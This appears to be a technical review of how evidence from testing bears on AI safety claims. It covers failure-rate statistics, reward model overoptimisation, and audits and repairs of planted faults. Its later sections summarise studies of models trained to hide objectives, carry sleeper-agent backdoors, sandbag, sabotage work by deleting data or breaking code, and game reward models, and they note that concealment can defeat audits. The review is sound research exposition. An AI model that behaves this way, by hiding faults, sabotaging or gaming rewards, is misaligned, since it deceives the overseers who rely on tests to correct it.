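Comparing the failure rates of two systems takes much more evidence than putting an upper limit on the failure rate of one. In Kaur's figures, 299 prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Detecting that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate takes about 3,679 prompts for each model, and the test would still miss the improvement one time in five. A developer may therefore have good evidence that a system rarely fails without being able to show that the latest repair improved it.

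### Evidence from before the test, and staged release

These results assume that the tests are almost the only evidence. Engineers usually also know something about how a system was built, and conservative Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge without making up what they don't know. Strigini and others at City, University of London developed much of the method.

Suppose a design review justifies 90% confidence that a program has no dangerous fault, but gives no idea how often it would fail if it had one. The method assumes whatever failure rate makes the forecast worst. A very high rate would almost certainly have shown up in the tests, and a very low one would rarely cause a failure afterwards, so the worst case lies in between. If x is the probability that a faulty program passes n trials, then after n clean trials the chance of a failure in the next n is 0.1 × (x − x²) / (0.9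 + 0.1x). This is at most 2.6%, compared with 50% for the observer who started with no information. Over the next 10n trials, the chance of a failure is at most 7.3%.

This somewhat supports cautious, staged release. A developer who starts with a small fleet and only doubles its total use after each clean stage never faces more than a 2.6% chance of failure in the next stage. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed this idea for self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*. It lets developers make useful claims about the next few months long before they can justify one about the system's whole lifetime.

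In the earlier paper *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Peter Bishop questioned the demand for ultra-reliability. He accepts that testing can't show that failures are rare enough for systems such as avionics. But he argues that outside protections can stop a software failure from becoming an accident, and that engineers correct faults once they appear in service. If they fix each fault after the first failure it causes, there can't be more failures than faults, however long the system runs.

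The main objection comes from Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). He argued that the real world may contain so many kinds of rare surprise that testing a car on the road and fixing each failure never makes it acceptably safe. Engineers fix the failures they have seen, and the fleet then meets different surprises. This matters for staged release because a larger fleet usually also drives in new places. The 2.6% limit assumes that the system and its conditions stay the same, which is no longer true when a company expands from Phoenix to Boston in winter.

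The initial 90% is also hard to justify. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong. The claim that a language model never fails is doubtful, because a model that samples its words gives some probability to a vast range of outputs, including bad ones. The developer would have to argue instead that the failure rate is below some tiny level, which is what the tests were meant to show. Conservative inference seems better suited to something like a sandbox, if its design is simple enough for engineers to check.

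### What repair does to the count

All these calculations apply only if the tested system is the one people will use, but iterative testing keeps changing the system. Statistically, each change produces a new system, whose count of clean trials starts at zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, so being confident in the repaired version requires being confident that the fix added no new fault. The only way they see to get that confidence is to run the repaired version for a long time.

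How strictly to apply this depends on the repair. If the developer removes the bug-fixing agent's permission to edit test files, the policy stays the same and much of the old record still applies, although nobody has seen what the agent does when the system refuses an edit. But retraining can change how the policy behaves in situations unrelated to the fault. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity even for ordinary software, so a developer would find it hard to show that the retrained policy is nearly the same as the old one.

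A developer can't measure a repaired system's failure rate by rerunning the same tests. Suppose a policy has 1,000 separate faults, each of which causes a failure in one session in 100,000, for a total failure rate of 1%. The developer runs 3,000 sessions, sees about 30 failures and repairs the 30 faults behind them without causing new ones. The failure rate is now 0.97%, but the same 3,000 sessions come back clean, and applying the rule of three to them would wrongly put the rate below 0.1%. The developer removed the faults that these sessions had revealed, so the clean rerun shows only that the repairs worked. A fresh sample of 3,000 sessions would produce about 29 failures.

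Once tests have guided a repair, they are no longer independent evidence about the overall failure rate. This is also true when they influence the system indirectly, such as when a developer picks the training settings that score best on them. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some test sets under controlled access, partly because developers' models come to do well on any public set.

Fresh tests in every round solve most of this problem, but a policy can still pass by luck. A policy with a failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 fresh sessions. If the developer goes through ten rounds of repairs that achieve nothing, and releases the policy the first time it passes, the chance of a lucky pass rises to 40%. Allowing only a 0.5% chance in each round keeps the total below 5%, and requires about 5,300 clean sessions per round instead of 3,000. This is the Bonferroni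 correction, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi recommend for testing several capabilities at once. The extra testing is modest, provided the developer decides in advance how many rounds to allow and can get fresh sessions for each.

### Forecasting from near-failures

Counting only passes and failures throws away information, because some passes are much closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to use that information by measuring each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response shows some unwanted behaviour. A prompt that has produced a refusal every time may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions. The researchers calculate this chance from the probabilities that the model gives to each word, or estimate it by sampling many responses.

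They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. As an invented example of the pattern they rely on, suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved as the prompts became ten times rarer. If this continues, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10⁻², and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10⁻¹. A developer could make that forecast from 1,000 prompts without seeing a failure.

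Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). They take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They then extend this line to make the forecast. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and rare events, justifies this method by showing that the upper tails of many distributions approach this shape.

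The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In another experiment, they varied the instructions given to a model and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, with an average error of 0.05.

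These are good results for a hard problem, but a tenfold error is large when deciding whether to release a system. The total risk also depends on all the prompts, not just the worst one. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-50,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once is 86%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too, with typical errors of more than a factor of ten. They extrapolated at most a thousandfold, and always to queries from the same source as the test set, so their results don't show how well the method works when users or attackers change what they ask.

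*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains that such forecasts tend to be too high, which is the safer error. A line fitted to the ten highest scores in a small sample usually overshoots the highest score in a larger one, for almost any sample sizes a developer would choose. The shape of the tail can add to the overshoot or partly cancel it. But the forecast can be far too low if real use includes a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that the test set misses, because the line then reflects only how risk grows among ordinary prompts and the data contain no sign of the other kind.

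They demonstrated this with a model that had a secret password and instructions never to reveal it. Most of the prompts were ordinary attempts to trick it, but a few contained strings that an algorithm had optimised to extract the password. In one illustrative run, the forecast for the highest chance of a leak among about 2,000 prompts was roughly 35%, but the true figure was about 93%.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. Training for accuracy alone often made the model predictable by making it more dangerous, so they blocked any update that would raise the risk on a task. On passwords not used in training, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, while ordinary training against leaks reduced it less than 20-fold. Both methods made leaks far rarer. In a second experiment, where an agent crossed small grids that sometimes contained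 traps, the two methods improved the forecast about equally until they added a statistical correction, which helped their method more.

The language model was tiny by current standards, with 0.6 billion parameters, and the grids were only eight by eight squares. More importantly, the researchers had created the rare kind of failure themselves and included examples of it in the training data. Developers could do the same for an attack they already know about, but not for a failure that nobody has thought of.

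## Experiments on reward models: do their test scores predict the trained policy?

The theorems show that a reward model with an excellent test score can still produce a bad policy, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers optimise against many reward models and judge the resulting policies. Human judgements are expensive, so most of these experiments use another AI model in place of people.

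### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Overoptimisation means training a policy so hard against a reward model that its score keeps rising while its true quality falls. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the measure of true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

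Two formulas fitted the results. Let s be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and let Q be the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n sampling: Q = s(a − b·s)

Reinforcement learning: Q = s(a − b·ln s)

The number a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the reward model's mistakes reduce that improvement. With best-of-n, quality peaks at s = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to zero, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they checked it on samples of up to 60,000.

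Larger reward models held up better under optimization. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the coefficient *a* hardly changed with the size of the reward model, so the benefit came from a smaller *b*. More data also helped, though reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same data four times made no difference, but four times as much new data helped substantially.

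Quality peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, though the larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better. This is mildly reassuring for developers of larger policies, but the comparison covers only two sizes, both tiny by today's standards.

The KL penalty made training settle earlier, but it didn't change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If the result holds more generally, the penalty is just a way of stopping early, and the developer still has to know when to stop. The developer can't judge this from the proxy's score, because it keeps rising after quality has peaked.

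Gao and colleagues think quality falls, rather than levelling off, mostly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. A reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then keep rewarding length when it is only padding. They had seen policies give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. If the reward model's errors were just random noise that followed a bell curve and was unrelated to quality, choosing higher scores would always raise quality, though by less than the scores suggest.

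### What later work added

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one. The researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the best gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers. This peak grew roughly as √(log M), which fitted far better than M or √M, though log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The √(log M) curve also fitted when they added realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels.

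Growth this slow means each tenfold increase in data adds a little less than the one before. The accompanying theory also gives a rule for how far to optimise, in which the KL divergence a developer can allow grows with log M. In best-of-n sampling, that means ten times as many comparisons justify drawing about ten times as many answers. Beyond that, extra optimisation risks making the policy worse. However, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, which is a milder form of optimisation than reinforcement learning.

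Rafailov and others, cited by Aouad and colleagues, found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It also appears with newer reward systems, in which an AI judge grades answers against a written checklist. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with judges deliberately given a bias, such as favouring answers that praise themselves. After a certain point in training, the biased score kept rising while the score without the bias stalled or fell.

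### Do benchmark scores predict the policy?

A developer without the compute to train a policy on every candidate reward model needs a less compute-intensive way to choose. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for this. It consists of prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each with one better and one worse answer. A reward model's score is the share of pairs in which it rates the better answer higher.

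*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared such scores with human votes on the trained policies. The researchers used each of nine popular reward models, most of them near the top of RewardBench, to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter chat model. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the copy to prefer the highest-scoring answer to another picked at random. They then entered the trained policies, along with some untrained models, on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. They collected 12,190 votes in six days.

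Five of the nine policies scored higher than the model they started from. The other four scored slightly lower, but within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy. One developer's 7-billion-parameter reward model produced a clearly better policy than the same developer's 20-billion-parameter one, even though the larger one had been better at picking out correct answers. The gains were small, since the best policy's lead over the starting model corresponds to winning about 55% of votes.

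Simple accuracy on pairs of answers that people had compared predicted the votes best. Its correlation with the policies' scores reached 0.77, or 0.80 when the researchers used each reward model's weakest categories instead of its average. The researchers suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. How well a reward model ranked 20 well-known chatbots overall had almost no predictive value, and RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the policies' scores.

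That last result is weaker evidence against RewardBench than it seems, because the researchers picked reward models that already did well on it, and a test can separate good models from bad ones yet fail to rank the best few. The 0.77 is also uncertain. With nine policies, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many metrics with the same nine outcomes, so the best metric's result is probably partly due to luck. Their training method also used a fixed set of answers from the starting model, so the policy could not search for new answers that the reward model would overrate, which is where the worst overoptimisation should come from. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning might behave differently.

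Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested both ways of using a reward model. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them new requests from real users. For each prompt, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when there are only two answers. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The researchers then used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and similar skills. Benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87.

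The results of reinforcement learning with 17 of these reward models were harder to predict. Poor reward models tended to give poor policies, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark all gave policies of about the same quality, provided they suited the policy being trained. A reward model built from a different starting model than the policy often gave much worse results, even with a top benchmark score. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of simply downloading the model.

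Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each training run, over a range of settings, so if quality peaked and then collapsed, their results would show only the peak. The plateau therefore suggests that a decent reward model is good enough for a developer who tests the policy during training. The results provide little evidence about what happens when a developer trusts the reward score and keeps training.

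### Equal accuracy, different policies

Real reward models differ in size, data and design, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of accuracy. Wen and colleagues controlled for this by training ten reward models from the same starting model, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each of the ten served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the improvement available from the true reward the policy still achieved when it optimised the proxy.

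| Experiment | Reward models | Method | Judge of the outcome | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Reinforcement learning | Another reward model | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Direct training on comparisons | Human votes | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-n | Standard tests | 0.87 |
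| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Reinforcement learning | Standard tests | Rough at the low end, then a plateau |

Wen and colleagues found respectable correlations, but reward models with nearly the same accuracy still gave policies of quite different quality. This shouldn't happen if errors are just noise, because accuracy would then determine how much of any rise in score is real. Wen and colleagues solved the equations for this share numerically, but the equations simplify to sin²(π × (accuracy − ½)). If a reward model is right on 75% of comparisons, half of any gain in score would be a real gain in quality. At 90%, the share would be about nine tenths.

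Their measurements included clear exceptions to this curve. With one reward model as the truth, quality hardly fell however hard they optimised, but with another it declined for almost every proxy. The test was also fairly lenient, because flipping labels at random should mostly produce noise-like errors. A real reward model may have learned a systematic mistake, such as scoring confident nonsense highly, and the link between accuracy and quality could easily be weaker in that case.

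*R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that write out their reasoning before judging and that perform similarly on three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. One policy kept improving in general knowledge, science, coding and instruction-following, while the other collapsed. Neither the benchmark scores nor the reward curves predicted the collapse, though a comparison of only two reward models doesn't show how common such collapses are.

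The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), on the Chinese company Alibaba's models, also concludes from repeated experiments that current reward model benchmarks don't accurately predict how well a policy trained on a reward model will perform.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. Reinforcement learning works by comparing the scores of the policy's answers, so if the scores are nearly the same, the policy has almost nothing to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), by Razin and colleagues, proves that when a reward model's scores vary little over the starting policy's answers, both the score and true quality will rise slowly.

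Suppose a reward model ranks every answer correctly, so its accuracy is perfect. It scores excellent answers far above good ones, but gives all mediocre answers scores between 0.50 and 0.51. A weak policy that only writes mediocre answers will learn very slowly from it, and might do better with a less accurate reward model that spreads its scores out. A stronger policy that already writes some good and excellent answers would learn quickly from the first reward model. So no benchmark that tests the reward model alone can identify the best one for every policy. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues found that the match between reward model and policy mattered so much, though the theorem is about the speed of learning and doesn't explain why a policy would collapse.

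Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, whether or not training would exploit them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some mistakes are harmless to training or even help it. The paper proposes versions of accuracy that weight each mistake by the harm it does. These usually predict the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

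### Repairs: better tests

Wen and colleagues tried several ways to improve on testing reward models by their accuracy on a fixed set of pairs. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation with policy quality only slightly, from about 0.64 to at most 0.69. Calibration, or how well scores match the actual chance of being right, barely correlated with policy quality (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for reinforcement learning), although Shum and colleagues had found it useful for coding agents.

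The choice of answers to compare in the test mattered more. For reinforcement learning, the most informative comparisons were between very good answers and middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because training pushes the policy towards answers near the top of the range, so the reward model has to be right there. Taking test answers from the model about to be optimised made no consistent difference. That fits the theory of coverage fairly well, since the data need to resemble the optimised policy more than the starting one. Rewriting the test prompts so that they differed from those used to judge the policy weakened the link between test scores and the policy's performance in reinforcement learning.

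*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists newer benchmarks for long documents, images and robustness in mathematics, but wider coverage doesn't guarantee better prediction. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. It predicted the ranking of results better than two rival benchmarks did, but its rank correlation was only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Another survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), still calls the relationship between accuracy and policy performance poorly understood.

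### Repairs: ensembles and retraining

Developers can also combine several reward models into an ensemble, so that a bad answer scores highly only if all of them overrate it. This works well when the models make different mistakes. In the theory section's example, the highest-scoring of 4,000 answers was worthless 98% of the time. The developer could add a second reward model that also overrates one answer in 1,000, and use the lower of the two scores. If the models' mistakes are independent, both will overrate only one answer in a million, and the chance of returning a worthless answer drops to 0.4%. If half of their mistakes are shared, that chance is still 86%.

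Reward models often share mistakes because developers train them on similar data and build them from similar language models. Eisenstein and others state in the subtitle of *Helping or Herding?*, which Aouad and colleagues cite, that ensembles of reward models mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it. The gain in accuracy from an ensemble can also be small. In tests by Frick and colleagues, an ensemble of AI judges agreed with human voters on 68.6% of comparisons, and the best single judge agreed on 67.7%.

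*Judging the Judges* (2026) averages out the quirks of individual AI judges and discards the answers on which they disagree most. The paper warns that this leaves shared biases in place and could discard a case in which one judge correctly spots a safety problem that the others miss. The filter could therefore make training steadier on average while removing the examples a safety team would want to see. The paper advises developers to audit the trained policy separately.

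The other repair is to keep retraining the reward model on the current policy's answers. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what this would achieve. If the developer covers the same total distance s in k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the expected gain becomes

Q = s(a − b·ln s + b·ln k)

At the distance where quality would peak in a single round, the formula predicts that four rounds would give about 2.4 times the improvement. This prediction assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail if the rounds become too short. As the policy improves, its remaining mistakes may also get harder for judges to notice, which would make later reward models worse. Even in the formula, retraining offsets only b, the part of the error that comes from unfamiliar answers. It does not change a, so ordinary noise in the reward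 model reduces the improvement as much as before.

Retraining can't correct the judges' own mistakes either. The experiments with a gold model leave out such mistakes because they treat the gold model's labels as true by definition. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. People making new comparisons through the same camera would have rewarded the same trick.

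### Average quality and rare harm

Most of the policies in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The experiments all measure average quality, usually helpfulness or correctness, so a rare disastrous answer would barely change the results. Each policy in the trial by Frick and colleagues took part in about 2,000 comparisons. A policy that gave a disastrous answer once in 10,000 times would have had an 82% chance of never showing one to a voter, and a single such answer would have lost it only one vote.

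RewardBench 2 includes 450 prompts about safety, on which the reward model should usually prefer a refusal to three answers that comply. The best reward models get over 95% of these right. But none of the seven tests behind the correlation of 0.87 measured how often a policy complies with harmful requests, so that correlation doesn't show that a good safety score leads to a safe policy. The set is also so small that even a perfect score would only rule out an error rate above about 0.7% on similar prompts, by the rule of three.

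Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for systems that can. Simpler failures can also stay hidden. In the experiments with planted biases, two settings produced no reward hacking at all, although the policy could have exploited the flaw. The researchers guess that the policy rarely showed the behaviour that the judge favoured, so it had not yet learned that this behaviour earned a high reward. It might have learned this with more training.

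## Experiments with known faults: can testing find and repair them?

A developer who tests a new model never learns how many faults the tests missed. Researchers can find out by deliberately training a fault into a model and then asking testers who don't know what it is to look for it. The share of these planted faults that testers find is an estimate of q₁, the chance that a test catches a faulty system.

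Planted faults also help in judging repairs. Researchers know which prompts triggered the fault, so they can retry them after the repair. They can also train the model further and see whether the fault returns, which would suggest that the repair had only hidden it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains why researchers don't simply study faults that arise by themselves. They often can't be certain that such a fault exists, and other influences are hard to control.

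### Finding planted faults

Marks and others ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this. Four teams with different levels of access then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

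Three successes in four attempts is encouraging, but the true detection rate could still be as low as 25%. The same teams can't try again because they now know the answer, so Anthropic replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. It solved the same puzzle in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many of these agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this puzzle while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new one. A different agent, which probed for any kind of bad behaviour, found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious conversations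 it produced.

AuditBench is a much larger test, with 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattering users, hard-coding the answers to impossible programming tests, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that describe it or on conversations that demonstrate it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to reveal the behaviour under questioning. An investigator agent questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

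With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. But the results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, it succeeded in only 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

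These rates make a clean audit fairly weak evidence that a model has no hidden fault. Suppose an audit finds 22% of hidden faults and never raises a false alarm. If the chance that a model has such a fault is 50% before the audit, it is still 44% after a clean result. If the audit finds 58% of faults, the chance falls to 30%. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so an agent running on a stronger model might do better.

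Some of the failures came from the investigator agent rather than its tools. On the model that hard-codes test answers, one interpretability tool found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another tool, intended to make models more honest, often led them to report faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

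Anthropic has also run a blind trial of a lighter version of its own release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They added two harmless models for comparison. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does this job in the company's real audits had two hours to read the results. He classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence about each saboteur.

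The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but mentioned it in its overall report for only one of the three models. The other two models' average scores also looked no worse than those of the harmless models, because all of the models often behaved erratically and this hid the sabotage. A developer who reads only the averages could miss a fault that the tests have already found.

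This case was also deliberately easy, because Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide from an audit. Catching three out of three can't rule out a true detection rate of 37%. Concealed faults are harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues report that testers in an earlier game couldn't identify deliberately underperforming models from their outputs alone. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that output-only testing missed a planted loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it served.

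Researchers can easily overrate a detection method when they already know which models are faulty. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that several techniques looked promising once the researchers knew which models were underperforming, but it warns that this is not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked without that knowledge.

### Repairs that remove a fault and repairs that hide it

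Finding a fault helps only if the developer can remove it. The classic warning is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and others trained models with backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. One was writing code with security holes. They then applied the standard safety methods: training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to avoid it.

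*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports that the backdoors survived every method and that adversarial training taught the models to conceal them better. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) more cautiously says that this happened in some instances, where the models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely. If developers penalise misbehaviour on prompts that resemble the trigger, a model can avoid the penalty by dropping the behaviour or by responding only to the exact trigger. Both outcomes look the same in a test that doesn't include the trigger.

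Some backdoors are easier to remove. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), researchers planted a backdoor that made a model output a fixed secret key, and ordinary further training on harmless code removed it. They point out two differences from Hubinger's experiment. Their trigger was unlike anything in the later training data, and they counted the backdoor as present only if the model returned the key exactly, so a model that got one character wrong would have counted as repaired.

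Some faults may fade with any further training, so a fair test of a repair must compare it with other training and credit it only with the difference. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) does this by training one set of models to ignore their triggers and another on similar text without triggers.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, measured directly how well repairs last. They trained a 20-billion-parameter model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint in the prompt, such as a claim that a senior researcher had given the answer as E. On questions it got right without a hint, the original model switched to the planted wrong answer 26.1% of the time when given a hint. After they planted the fault, the rate was 70.3%.

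They compared several repairs. The simplest trained the model to imitate good answers to questions that contained hints. Another used reinforcement learning that rewarded the right answer and penalised the planted one. Their own method, PEARL, adds practice in recovering from cheating. It cuts off a saved cheating answer partway, has the model continue from there, and rewards the model for reaching the right answer.

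| Repair | Cheating rate after repair | After 6,000 unrelated training examples | After 2,000 new examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The last column is less worrying, because few developers would retrain a model on examples of cheating. The researchers had used 2,000 examples to plant the fault, so if the training settings were similar, every repair left the model with some resistance. But the unrelated examples were worked reasoning problems, which any developer might add to improve a model, and they roughly doubled the cheating rate after every repair. A developer who repairs a fault early in training therefore needs to test for it again at the end.

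The best method also depended on the model. In a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, the repair from imitating good answers lasted longer than the repair from PEARL when the researchers retrained the model on 2,000 examples of cheating. Pushing that model away from its bad answers gave the lowest cheating rate right after repair, 0.6%, but the model had stopped giving the planted answer because it could hardly answer at all. It got only 0.7% of the hinted questions right.

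He and colleagues also planted a broader fault by training the larger model on insecure code. This led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medication to someone who was bored. The share of harmful answers fell from 29.5% to 3.8% with imitation and to 1.0% with PEARL. After 18,000 further examples of insecure code, it rose back to 14.8% with imitation but stayed under 2% with PEARL. Unrelated reasoning problems made little difference this time. The main test used only eight questions, asked 100 times each, so it covers a narrow range of situations.

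A repair may also work in one setting and fail in another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and others studied models that had learned to exploit their rewards during training and then misbehaved more broadly. Safety training restored good behaviour in chat-like tests but not in agentic ones, and other repairs worked better. The developer of the bug-fixing agent could easily miss such a failure, because chat-like tests are much cheaper to run than long coding tasks. The saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained also behaved differently depending on context. They sabotaged Anthropic's own work far more than other tasks, and would have been hard to tell from harmless models without tests that resembled that work.

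### Automated repair of ordinary faults

The most favourable results for iterative testing come from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents run the whole cycle of training, testing and repair on ten failures. All ten were existing weaknesses, rather than planted ones, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and public benchmarks already measured them. An earlier agent, which Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe in *A3*, had already reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias.

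| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when pressured |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
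| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on a failure. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. An AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's behaviour. The agent then trained the target model for about half an hour, a separate program scored the result, and the score went on a leaderboard that all five agents could see. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

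For each failure, the agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five benchmarks at once. Each benchmark score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the method closed. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero overall, rather than the 60% an ordinary average would give. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

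Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. These are real improvements, but they support only the claim that known failures have become rarer. If a model failed on 20% of a benchmark's prompts, closing 26% of the gap would still leave it failing on about 15%.

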